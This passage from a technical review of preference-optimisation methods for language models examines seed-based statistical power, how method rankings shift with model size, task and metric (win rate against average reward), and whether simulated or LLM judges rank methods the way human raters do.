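| DPOP | Reweighted loss | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | Squared loss | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | Separate good and bad labels, not pairs | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | Loss stops at a set margin | 49.9% | 2.4 | +0.1 | 0.94 |
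| DPO | – | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | No reference policy | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | No reference policy; adjusts for length | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | < 0.0001 |

Eleven variants had a higher average than DPO and eight had a lower one, but only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse. ORPO and DPOP would have passed the usual significance threshold for a single comparison, but they did not pass the threshold corrected for multiple comparisons.

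### What five seeds could have detected

DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.27 points between runs. If a variant has the same standard deviation, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of $2.27\sqrt{2/5}$, or 1.44 points. At the corrected threshold, $t$ must exceed about 4.3, so the observed difference must be at least 6.2 points. For an 80% chance of passing the test, the true difference must be about 7.8 points.

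Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point, or 0.8 standard deviations. In fact, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations with five seeds is about 2% after the correction, and only about 20% without it. A standard approximation for the number of seeds per method, used by Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, is

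$$n\gtrsim2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, $\Delta$ is the true difference, and the two $z$ values depend on the significance threshold and the desired chance of detection. With $z$ values of 3.01 and 0.84 for Li's threshold and an 80% chance, detecting a one-point difference would take about 150 seeds per method, and a three-point difference nearly 20.

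The results therefore do not show that the variants are equal to DPO. Even for the hinge variant, whose average was almost identical to DPO's, the uncorrected 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3.3 to +3.5 points. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn against reading a non-significant result as proof of no difference. They also demonstrate the opposite error with a test in which two copies of the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, run with five seeds each, appeared to differ significantly (p = 0.031).

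A software fault makes the variation in Li's runs harder to interpret. The training code did not pass the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so runs with different seeds saw the examples in the same order. For 12 of the 20 variants, the final training loss was identical in all five runs, which suggests that the seed had no effect on training. Yet Li reports that accuracy varied across runs for every variant. The models always chose the most likely next token, so identical models should have given identical answers, and Li does not explain why accuracy varied.

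After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three working seeds each. DPO averaged 49.1% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while KTO and SimPO still varied by about 1.8 points. At DPO's level of variation, five seeds could detect differences of roughly two to three points, but three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation.

Variation between seeds also differs greatly between experiments. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.5 points over three training seeds, which is small compared with the new method's gain of 3.9 to 4.6 points over ordinary DPO. A pilot run with several seeds is therefore a better way to choose the number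 of seeds than a fixed rule.

Some papers repeat only the evaluation, not the training. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results over five seeds, but the seeds change only how a trained policy samples its answers.

### Changes in ranking with model size

SimPO had the lowest accuracy of the offline methods at the three smaller sizes and the highest at 7 billion parameters. The table uses the corrected runs where they exist and leaves out two versions of GRPO that did poorly.

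| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

The 7-billion-parameter results have the least support. Li planned two seeds per method but ran them before fixing the fault, so the two runs were identical and each method has only one distinct result. At 3 billion parameters, DPO has two distinct runs, which scored 16.5% and 12.4%, and the other methods have one each. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters could easily be due to chance, but its nine-point lead over supervised fine-tuning is less likely to be.

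The reversal also depends on how strictly answers are matched. The table uses strict matching, which requires the expected format. Under a more flexible rule, DPO ranks first at 7 billion parameters with 85.0%, followed by IPO, KTO, SimPO (81.0%) and supervised fine-tuning (80.3%). SimPO therefore drops from first place to fourth with the same policies. Formatting also explains the strange dip at 3 billion parameters, where the starting model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one.

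Li trained the largest models differently from the others, using LoRA, which trains only small add-on weights. To separate this from the effect of size, Li repeated three methods with LoRA at 3 billion parameters and found little change. This makes LoRA a less likely cause of the reversal but does not rule it out, because Li lacked the resources for full training at 7 billion parameters.

### Changes in ranking between tasks

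Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems, without training on them. Five methods' scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, where SimPO moved from last place to second. Sampling error alone is about 0.6 points per score, so the new order is weak evidence of which method is better. On three tests of general reasoning, every trained model averaged within 0.3 points of the starting model. The short training on GSM8K seems to have had little effect on other tasks, so the methods scored about the same there. These results don't show how the methods would rank after training on those tasks.

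From these results, Li estimates the effects of four choices on accuracy: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the training paradigm, 9 for online against offline training and 1 for the loss function. Each figure depends heavily on what it includes:

- **Model size.** The starting models' scores rise by 56 points from the smallest to the largest. But this includes differences in formatting, and the smallest model saw no worked examples in its prompts while the largest saw eight.
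- **Online against offline.** SGRPO's lead was 8.9 points over DPO but only 3.6 over supervised fine-tuning.
- **Loss function.** DPO, IPO and KTO were 1.2 points apart at 1.5 billion parameters before Li fixed the seeds and 3.2 points apart afterwards. SimPO's deficit of 11.5 points is also an effect of the loss function.

### Comparing methods after tuning

SimPO's poor results may come from its settings. Its loss is

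$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_w-\ell_l)-\gamma\big),$$

where $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the winning and losing responses. Li set $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$. The expression in brackets then reaches zero only when the gap between the averages is $\gamma/\beta=5$, which means the winner's tokens are typically about 150 times as likely as the loser's. Training therefore hardly eases off on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

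Li describes the settings as published defaults, but *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites a recommended ratio of 0.5, a tenth of Li's. In its experiments, the best $\beta$ for SimPO was between 0.5 and 20.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight offline methods, usually trying at least six values of $\beta$ and up to four learning rates for each. They used about 650 processor days, compared with Li's 235 processor hours, though on different hardware. Tuning could matter far more than the choice of method. On Reddit summaries, tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points. Once tuned, all eight methods had win rates between 87% and 93%, as judged by GPT-4o.

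The researchers did find a difference between two families of loss. Pairwise losses, such as those of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend only on the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. Pointwise losses push the winner's score up and the loser's down separately. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback had win rates of 26.8% to 28.3% with the pairwise methods and 20.8% to 23.2% with the pointwise methods on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an automatic judge and adjusts for length.

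There are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, and the pairwise–pointwise split gave the largest difference in favour of the first group. The probability of this happening by chance is 1/70, or 0.014. This test doesn't measure variation between training seeds, but the pattern is unlikely to depend on one lucky run, because every pairwise method still beat every pointwise one when the researchers averaged each method's three best settings. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B, and with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. It was weak or absent with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

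Their explanation is that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to correct the average score for each prompt, which does not help it rank the responses. This happens because adding the same amount to both scores changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. In a test with tiny neural networks, the two families did equally well when the average score was the same for every prompt. When it varied, pairwise losses did better at intermediate network sizes, but the smallest networks showed no clear gap and the largest solved the task with either loss.

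Li's results show no such split. Of two variants related to the pointwise methods, CalDPO scored 2.4 points above DPO and APO scored 1.7 points below it. This is compatible with the finding that the families differ little in small models, although Li's test could easily have missed a gap of a few points.

The two studies broadly agree on the pairwise methods. After tuning, the four pairwise methods were within 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter model. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that IPO, KTO, ORPO and CPO did not consistently beat DPO at writing product reviews.

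### Methods against datasets

The choice of preference data often matters more than the choice among well-tuned methods. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets, and its average score across several kinds of task ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. When they compared PPO with DPO on five of the datasets, using the same labelled data for both, PPO scored higher on all five, but by only 0.7 points on average.

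A much smaller change to the data made a difference of the same size. In UltraFeedback, each response has an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Choosing the winners by the average of the separate scores, instead of the overall score, raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0.

These ranges exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because 14 datasets have more chances to produce an extreme result than two methods do. The datasets also varied in size, from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs. The two lowest averages came from Chatbot Arena data, which greatly reduced the model's safety scores. Without those two, the range across datasets shrinks from 9.5 points to 4.8.

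In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public datasets while keeping DPO and its training settings fixed. Depending on the dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged between 50.2 and 54.0 over 14 benchmarks, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model between 57.0 and 59.6. Scores varied more on single tasks. Llama's score for following precise instructions, for example, ranged from 69.9 to 80.4.

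On GSM8K, the effects of data and method look closer in size. The Qwen model's accuracy varied by 5.5 points across the five datasets. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments with the same base model, accuracy varied by 4.1 points across eight tuned methods trained on one dataset. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different fine-tuning and test prompts, but it gives little reason to treat the choice of method as negligible on this task.

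Some of the difference between datasets comes from questionable labels. Djuhera and colleagues scored the responses with a separate reward model, whose preferences matched only 70–80% of the recorded ones in four of the five datasets. Relabelling every pair with an experiment's own oracle removes this source of variation, but the choice of prompts and responses can still affect the result.

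## Win rate, expected reward and training loss can disagree

Most of the experiments described so far rank methods by win rate, but Gao and colleagues reported average gold scores, and developers often watch the training loss. Which of two policies ranks higher can depend on which of these three measures is used.

### From preference data to win rate

Zhang and Ranganath start from the way preference data arise. Someone draws a prompt and two responses, and a rater picks one. Such data carry information about how often prompts and responses occur and how likely one response is to beat another. This is the basis for the two requirements described earlier, which together limit an evaluation to the form

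$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[h\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the opponent and $h$ is any increasing function. The ordinary win rate is the case $h(p)=p$.

They then divide training methods by whether the objective has this form, with or without a KL penalty. Nash learning's objective does, with $h(p)=p$ and the policy itself as the opponent. RLHF's does too, with $h(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Under a Bradley–Terry oracle, these log-odds equal the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the evaluation becomes the policy's average reward minus the opponent's. The objectives of DPO and supervised fine-tuning on winning responses don't have this form.

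Methods in the group have two theoretical advantages. Any improvement in the objective is an improvement in the corresponding form of win rate, less any KL penalty, and the ideal solution is the best policy by that standard. Fine-tuning on winners lacks the second advantage. Suppose that both responses in each pair come from $\mu$, and let $w(y)$ be the win rate of response $y$ against $\mu$. A policy that imitates the winners perfectly gives each response with probability $2\mu(y)w(y)$, so

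$$W(\pi,\mu)=2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(y)^2\big]=\tfrac12+2\,\mathrm{Var}(w).$$

If the oracle always picks the better response and there are no ties, $w$ is uniform between 0 and 1, with variance 1/12. The win rate is then two-thirds, the limit for best-of-2 sampling, and more data of the same kind cannot raise it.

But the theorem does not determine whether to use win rate or average reward. Average reward belongs to the same family when preferences follow Bradley–Terry, because $h$ can be any increasing function. A method that optimises win rate in this broad sense can lower the ordinary win rate.

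### A lower loss with a lower win rate

With a Bradley–Terry oracle and sufficient data, DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, but before training reaches it, a lower DPO loss need not mean a better policy. Zhang and Ranganath give an example for online DPO, in which the pairs come from the policy being scored. One policy has a loss of 0.51 and a win rate of 0.54, while another has a loss of 0.78 and a win rate of 0.67. These printed figures are inconsistent with the probabilities stated in the example, which with $\beta=1$ give losses of about 0.69 and 0.86 and win rates of about 0.51 and 0.78. With either set of figures, the policy with the lower loss wins less often.

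A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose the oracle always prefers response 1 to response 2, and prefers both to response 3. The reference policy produces responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 18%, 2% and 80%, and $\beta=1$.

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Online DPO loss | Win rate against reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst response | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.69 | 40% |
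| Reference policy | 18% | 2% | 80% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Only the two better responses | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.50 | 86% |

The last policy has made response 1 only 2.8 times as likely as before, but response 2 is now 25 times as likely. On pairs of the two, its margin therefore favours the wrong response by a factor of nine, and the loss is log 10, or 2.3. The other half of its pairs contain the same response twice, for which the loss is always log 2, so the average is 1.50. Abandoning response 3 does not lower the loss, because that response no longer appears in the policy's pairs. The policy that always gives the worst response produces only pairs of identical responses, so its loss stays at log 2.

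### Why direct optimisation did not always win

Zhang and Ranganath also trained language models with methods from both groups. The methods that optimise a form of win rate did not do consistently better, despite their theoretical advantages. A run's success in optimising its own objective predicted its win rate better than the choices that determine the objective's ideal solution did. Zhang and Ranganath attribute the disappointing results to the difficulty of optimisation, and recommend either improving optimisation or bringing methods such as DPO closer to win-rate objectives.

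One source of difficulty is visible in the gradient. For a single prompt and a fixed opponent $\mu$, the effect of a response's logit $\theta_y$ on the win rate is

$$\frac{\partial W(\pi,\mu)}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big[W(y,\mu)-W(\pi,\mu)\big].$$

If the policy wins 50% of the time and gives a response with a 99% win rate only once in 1,000 answers, the gradient for that response is about 0.0005, and training has to sample about 1,000 answers to see it once. DPO's gradient for a labelled pair has no factor of $\pi(y)$, so DPO pushes a rare winner up as strongly as a common one if the dataset contains the rare one. An objective with a better solution can therefore produce a worse policy in a limited number of steps.

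The evaluation used 100 test prompts, so small differences between methods are uncertain. The researchers sharpened the judge's preferences with a temperature of 0.2, which raises the odds to the fifth power, so a preference of 60% becomes 88%. Sharpening removes some of the benefit of using probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts, and it can change which policy wins.

### The labelling rule is part of the metric

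Suppose policy A always earns a reward of 1, while policy B earns 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. B has the higher average reward, 4. But a judge that always picks the higher reward gives A a win rate of 60%, because A wins whenever B earns 0.

A Bradley–Terry judge with the same rewards prefers B. A's win rate is now

$$0.6\,\sigma(1)+0.4\,\sigma(-9)\approx0.6\times0.731+0.4\times0.0001\approx0.44.$$

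Each of A's narrow wins now counts as only 73% of a win, while each of B's large wins still counts as almost 100%. Sampling yes/no verdicts from the Bradley–Terry probabilities would give the same 44% on average, so the expected win rate depends on how the judge turns rewards into preferences, not on whether it records probabilities or verdicts.

The scale of the rewards matters too. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the order of the responses unchanged, and B's average is still four times A's, but a Bradley–Terry judge may change its verdict:

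| Judge | A's win rate against B |
|---|---|
| Higher reward always wins | 60% |
| Bradley–Terry, rewards multiplied by 5 | 60% |
| Bradley–Terry, rewards doubled | 53% |
| Bradley–Terry, original rewards | 44% |
| Bradley–Terry, rewards divided by 100 | 49% |

Multiplying the rewards by 5 is equivalent to using a temperature of 0.2, so the sharpening that Zhang and Ranganath used would make A win here instead of lose. When all the reward gaps are small, the Bradley–Terry win rate is approximately ½ plus a quarter of the difference in average reward, so the two measures rank the policies the same way. When the gaps are large, the win rate depends only on the order of the rewards.

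An experiment that reports a win rate under a scalar reward model therefore needs to specify the model, the labelling rule and the scale. The rule used to label the training data also matters. Gao and colleagues' gold model always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, and under that rule B's best response would get the same labels if its reward were 1.1 instead of 10.

### Best-of-n under the two measures

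The choice of measure can also change which method looks best in theory. Huang, Block and colleagues showed in 2025 that best-of-*n* is suboptimal for average reward, and that a more complicated version with a χ² penalty is optimal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about best-of-*n* when the measure is win rate.

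Their selection method draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and picks one using a proxy reward. The true judge always prefers the response with the higher true reward and counts a tie as half a win. They assume that the proxy and the true reward disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of pairs drawn from the reference policy, with half weight if only one of them has a tie. They make no assumption about the size of the errors in reward. The standard of comparison is some good policy $\pi^*$, and its distance from the reference policy is

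$$\mathcal{E}_M=\sum_y\max\big(\pi^*(y)-M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),\,0\big),$$

the part of its probability that exceeds $M$ times the reference policy's. With the reference policy as the opponent, the win rate of best-of-*N* falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times

$$N\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)+\mathcal{E}_{N/\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

The first term grows with $N$ because best-of-*N* can make a response up to $N$ times as likely as before, including responses that the proxy scores wrongly. The second term falls because more samples make it easier to find the responses that $\pi^*$ would produce. Sriraman and Block prove that no selection method with the same access can guarantee a much better trade-off, so best-of-*N* with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

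Too large an $N$ still causes overoptimisation. They propose preventing this by choosing at random among the top $1/M$ of responses by proxy score, so that drawing more samples no longer makes the selection more extreme. They also prove that the χ² version's shortfall in win rate can be any number of times larger than this rule's.

Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses have a proxy score of 100 but are actually the worst responses. The other 99% have correct proxy scores, spread evenly between 0 and 1.

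| Selection rule | Win rate against reference |
|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 82% |
| Best of 100 | 37% |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 86% |
| χ² penalty, best possible setting | 50% |

The χ² rule weights each response by how far its proxy score exceeds a threshold, so the false scores of 100 dominate. It avoids losing only if the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy at the reference. The other rules use only the order of the scores, so a false score of 100 does no more damage than a false score of 2.

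The example also shows that the two analyses differ in their assumptions about the proxy's errors as well as in their measures. The earlier analysis assumed that the proxy's average squared error is small. Here that error is about 100, although the proxy and the true reward disagree on only 2% of pairs. Best-of-*n* therefore looks better partly because the assumption about errors changed. When every reward is 0 or 1, as with a mathematics checker, average reward and win rate rank policies identically, so the conflict disappears.

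The new assumption also can't prevent a large loss of average reward. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth between 0 and 1. A policy that always gives the rare response has a win rate of 99.995% against the reference policy, and one that always gives the best of the rest has 99.99%. The first policy's average reward is about 1,000 times as high, but a proxy that failed to recognise the rare response's high value would make almost no pairwise errors.

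These are worst-case guarantees, and they are loose for realistic proxies. If a proxy agrees with the oracle on 80% of pairs, the first term of the bound exceeds 1 with only four samples, even if the constant is 1. No shortfall in win rate can be that large, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee in that case. It supports best-of-*n* as a general approach, but developers cannot use it to choose the number of samples.

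### When the opponent is not the reference policy

Many evaluations use a stronger opponent than the reference policy. Sriraman and Block extend their result to any opponent that never gives a response more than $L$ times as often as the reference policy does. The error term for best-of-*N* is then $L$ times as large, because the opponent may often give the responses that the proxy scores wrongly. For the top-$1/M$ rule, both main terms grow by a factor of $L$, and the error from a limited sample shrinks more slowly, as $\sqrt{M/N}$ instead of $1/N$.

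For long responses, $L$ can be very large. If an opponent makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than the reference policy does, the whole response is about 13,800 times as likely. The researchers chose this condition for convenience and leave open whether the factor of $L$ is necessary.

The choice of opponent can also reverse a win-rate ranking, even when the true rewards are known. Against a policy that always earns a reward of 0.5, A from the earlier example wins every time and B wins 40% of the time. Against a policy that always earns 5, A never wins and B still wins 40% of the time. B's average reward is three points higher than A's whichever opponent is used.

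### The case for each measure

Win rate needs only comparisons, which are often all that raters can provide. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, question why the Bradley–Terry model should be able to turn comparisons into reward values, especially when raters compare each response with few others. They argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. The right order is enough for best-of-*n*, but not for comparing average rewards. For example, capping rewards at 2 keeps 0, 1 and 10 in order but reduces B's average from 4 to 0.8, below A's.

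Even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, comparisons provide little information about the size of large reward gaps. A response with a reward of 10 would lose to one with a reward of 1 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and a response with a reward of 7 would lose to that same response about once in 400, so a few hundred labels would hardly be enough to distinguish a reward of 10 from a reward of 7. Average reward may therefore depend heavily on values that the data barely determine, while the size of the gaps doesn't affect win rate under a judge that always picks the response with the higher reward.

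Average reward, on the other hand, depends on the size of each gain or loss. Suppose a new policy words 95% of its medical answers slightly better than the old one but gives dangerous advice in the other 5%. A judge that always picks the better answer gives it a win rate of 95%. If better wording gains 1 point and dangerous advice loses 100, its average reward is 4.05 points lower than the old policy's. A Bradley–Terry judge would still give it a win rate of 69%, because no single loss can count for more than one comparison. Average reward can also be computed without an opponent and always puts policies in a single order, whereas win rates can form a cycle even under a scalar oracle, as in the dice example.

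This advantage depends on an oracle whose scores reflect how bad the dangerous advice is. Experimenters can write a rule that includes the severity directly, but a gold model trained on comparisons may have learned only that the advice is worse. To measure such harm reliably, experimenters would need ratings of severity as well as preferences.

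## Whether rankings under a simulated oracle hold for people and other judges

Researchers who compare methods under a simulated oracle usually hope that the best method would also be best with human preferences. Dubois and colleagues tested this in AlpacaFarm by running several methods twice, once with simulated preferences and once with human ones.

### Why the simulated annotators had to disagree

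The 13 simulated annotators were five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003. The prompts differed in format, in the number of worked examples and in how many pairs the model judged at once. One GPT-4 prompt favoured long answers and another short ones. The researchers replaced half of the verdicts with coin tosses to flip a quarter of the training labels.

Variability here is how often one verdict differed from the majority of three others. It was 35% for people, 43% for the training annotators, 26% for the same annotators without the flips, and 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt.

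These differences affected the ranking of methods. The methods overoptimised their proxy with human labels and with the noisy simulated ones, but not with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. With the single-prompt labels, best-of-1024 also looked much better than PPO, which contradicts the human results.

Most of the effect came from the random flips. In tests with best-of-*n*, the 13 annotators without flips produced no overoptimisation, while a single GPT-4 prompt with flips seemed to produce some. The flips halve the margin by which labels favour the better response, so a proxy needs at least four times as many labels to detect the same preference as reliably. The 10,000 noisy labels therefore carried no more information about that preference than about 2,500 clean ones.

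The researchers chose 25% because it was the lowest rate they tested that caused overoptimisation. The resemblance to the human curves is partly a result of that choice, so the ranking of methods is a more independent test of the simulator.

### Two pipelines with the same opponent

Both pipelines began with a LLaMA model of 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. This model wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, and both the simulated annotators and crowdworkers labelled them. The simulated annotators, now without flips, judged the policies from the simulated pipeline against Davinci003, and crowdworkers did the same for those from the human pipeline.

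| Method | Use of preferences | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reinforcement learning on a proxy | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | Proxy selects from 1,024 responses | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | Fine-tuning on best-of-*n* responses | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | None | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting model | None | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | Fine-tuning on the winning responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |

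The paper's headline result is a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the simulated and human rankings, where 1 means an identical order. This figure also includes four models that the researchers did not train (GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and the original LLaMA), for which only the judge differed between the two scores. Their human win rates ran from 6.5% to 69.8%, so most were easy to rank. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that including systems of very different quality can inflate a rank correlation even if the judge cannot tell the best ones apart.

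Without those four models, the correlation across the table's six rows is 0.94. Only four of the six learn from preferences, and their order is the same in both pipelines, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is reasonable evidence that the simulator can distinguish strong methods from weak ones, but not that it can rank close competitors. PPO's simulated lead over best-of-1024 was only 1.8 points, and each win rate had a standard error of about 1.7.

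The test also left out DPO, which the researchers never trained on the human labels even though it had tied with PPO at 46.8% in simulation. They left out two other methods because these had done poorly in development, so the test could not show whether the simulator underrated them.

The sizes of the gains matched less well than their order. PPO's win rate was about 10 points above the starting model's in simulation and 11 points above it with people. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation but only 1.4 with people. Binary FeedME did not appear to lower the win rate in simulation, but with people its win rate was 6.4 points below the starting model's. The best settings also differed. The researchers used a KL penalty ten times as large for PPO with human preferences as with simulated ones.

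People did not necessarily prefer the policies trained in simulation. Crowdworkers gave the best PPO policy from the simulated pipeline a win rate of 43%, compared with 44% for the starting model, even though the policy had gained about 10 points under the simulated judges. PPO trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt reached 50% with people, although that annotator had given a misleading comparison of methods. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend using the noisy simulator to choose a method, then retraining with that method on human preferences. For training a model to deploy directly, they recommend the more consistent single-prompt annotator.

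### Agreement on pairs and agreement on rankings

AlpacaFarm's pool of simulated evaluation annotators agreed with the majority of three human raters on 65% of pairs, about as often as a fourth human rater did, and the best GPT-4 prompts agreed slightly more often. But agreement on single pairs does not determine whether an oracle will rank methods correctly.

Suppose people compare methods A and B on 1,000 prompts and prefer A's response on 550. One oracle disagrees with them on 100 prompts, each time choosing B's response. Another disagrees far more often, but at the same rate whether people prefer A's response or B's.

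| Judge | Agreement with people | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 55% |
| Oracle with one-sided errors | 90% | 45% |
| Oracle with even errors | 70% | 52% |

The oracle with the higher agreement gets the ranking wrong. To see why, let $w$ be A's win rate with people, $a$ the share of all pairs on which the oracle wrongly favours A, and $b$ the share on which it wrongly favours B. Then

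$$\text{agreement}=1-(a+b),\qquad \text{A's oracle win rate}=w+a-b.$$

The agreement rate depends on the total number of errors, but their effect on the ranking depends on how many more favour one method than the other. At 65% agreement, a win rate could shift by as much as 35 points if all the errors favoured the same method. Errors that are equally likely in both directions only shrink the lead, in this example from 5 points to 2, and about six times as many comparisons would make up for that. More comparisons cannot correct errors that mostly favour one method.

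*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) found both kinds of error in practice. Five language models judged 4,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, where users had already voted for one response in each pair. The responses came from nine systems, which form 36 pairs. In the table, Cohen's kappa measures agreement on single verdicts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The last column, calculated from the published rank correlations, gives the number of pairs of systems that each judge ordered differently from the voters.

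| Judge | Cohen's kappa | System pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 of 36 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku often disagreed with individual voters but still ranked the systems in almost the same order as the voters did. In 23 pairs of systems, one system had won at least 60% of the human votes. For 22 of these pairs, 25 verdicts from either Flash-Lite or Haiku were nearly always enough to identify the voters' favourite. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus failed to identify the favourite reliably in eight of the 23 pairs, and Luna failed in 16.

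Luna's errors strongly favoured Anthropic's three systems, which it scored 24.5 points higher than the voters did. The voters had ranked those systems last. Han and Kim ran Luna with reasoning turned off, which may partly explain the errors. They also point out that the votes measure which answer users liked, which need not be the more correct one.

A judge's favouritism towards one company's models should matter less when every method starts from the same model. But the resulting policies are also more alike, so a smaller bias can reverse their order. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that low agreement on pairs is often a poor reason to reject a judge, because most disagreements concern texts of similar quality and have little effect on the overall ranking. This is less reassuring when an experiment aims to rank two methods of similar quality.

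### Using a judge that did not guide the policy

A separate judge can reveal overoptimisation that the training judge's scores do not show. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train policies with judges that did not reason. The policies' scores from those judges rose while their scores from a separate gold judge fell.

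In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) separated the two roles on four datasets by training the oracle on all the training pairs and giving the methods only a tenth of them. Any quirk in a dataset's labels could still affect both the oracle and the methods. For two other datasets, Skywork and Nectar, they used existing reward models from other developers as oracles.

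Alignment-aware decoding (AAD) changes how a DPO model generates text without changing its training. At each step, it keeps only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, then picks the one whose probability DPO has raised by the largest factor. The alternatives included greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and best-of-2 with a proxy trained on the same tenth of the data.

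For Skywork and Nectar, GPT-4 served as a second judge. The table gives AAD's win rate against greedy decoding from the same DPO model.

| Preference data | Policy | Reward-model oracle | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama 3B | 72% | 76% |
| Skywork | Qwen 0.6B | 66% | 73% |
| Nectar | Llama 3B | 98% | 76% |
| Nectar | Qwen 4B | 85% | 54% |
| Nectar | Qwen 0.6B | 84% | 44% |

AAD's gains persisted on Skywork but shrank on Nectar, where its win rate was lower under GPT-4 than under the oracle in all 16 combinations of policy and rival method. With the smallest policy, the ranking reversed.

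Berdoz and colleagues also collected 502 judgments from 40 people on the Llama 3B policy trained with Skywork data. AAD still ranked first, but its win rate against greedy DPO was only 58.7%, below the 72% and 76% from the two automatic judges. Against the other three alternatives, its human win rates of 71% to 74% were close to the automatic ones. The published ratings imply that people also compared the alternatives with one another. If the judgments were spread evenly over all ten pairs of methods, each human win rate is based on about 50 judgments and has a standard error of 6 or 7 points. The smaller lead over greedy DPO could therefore be partly due to chance.

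The order of the other methods changed more. Best-of-2 had a higher average reward than greedy DPO under the oracle, but people rated it last, 108 Elo points below greedy DPO, which corresponds to a win rate of about 65% for greedy DPO. Part of this reversal comes from comparing average reward with a measure based on wins. Under the oracle, best-of-2 won 26% of its comparisons with AAD, and greedy DPO won 28%.

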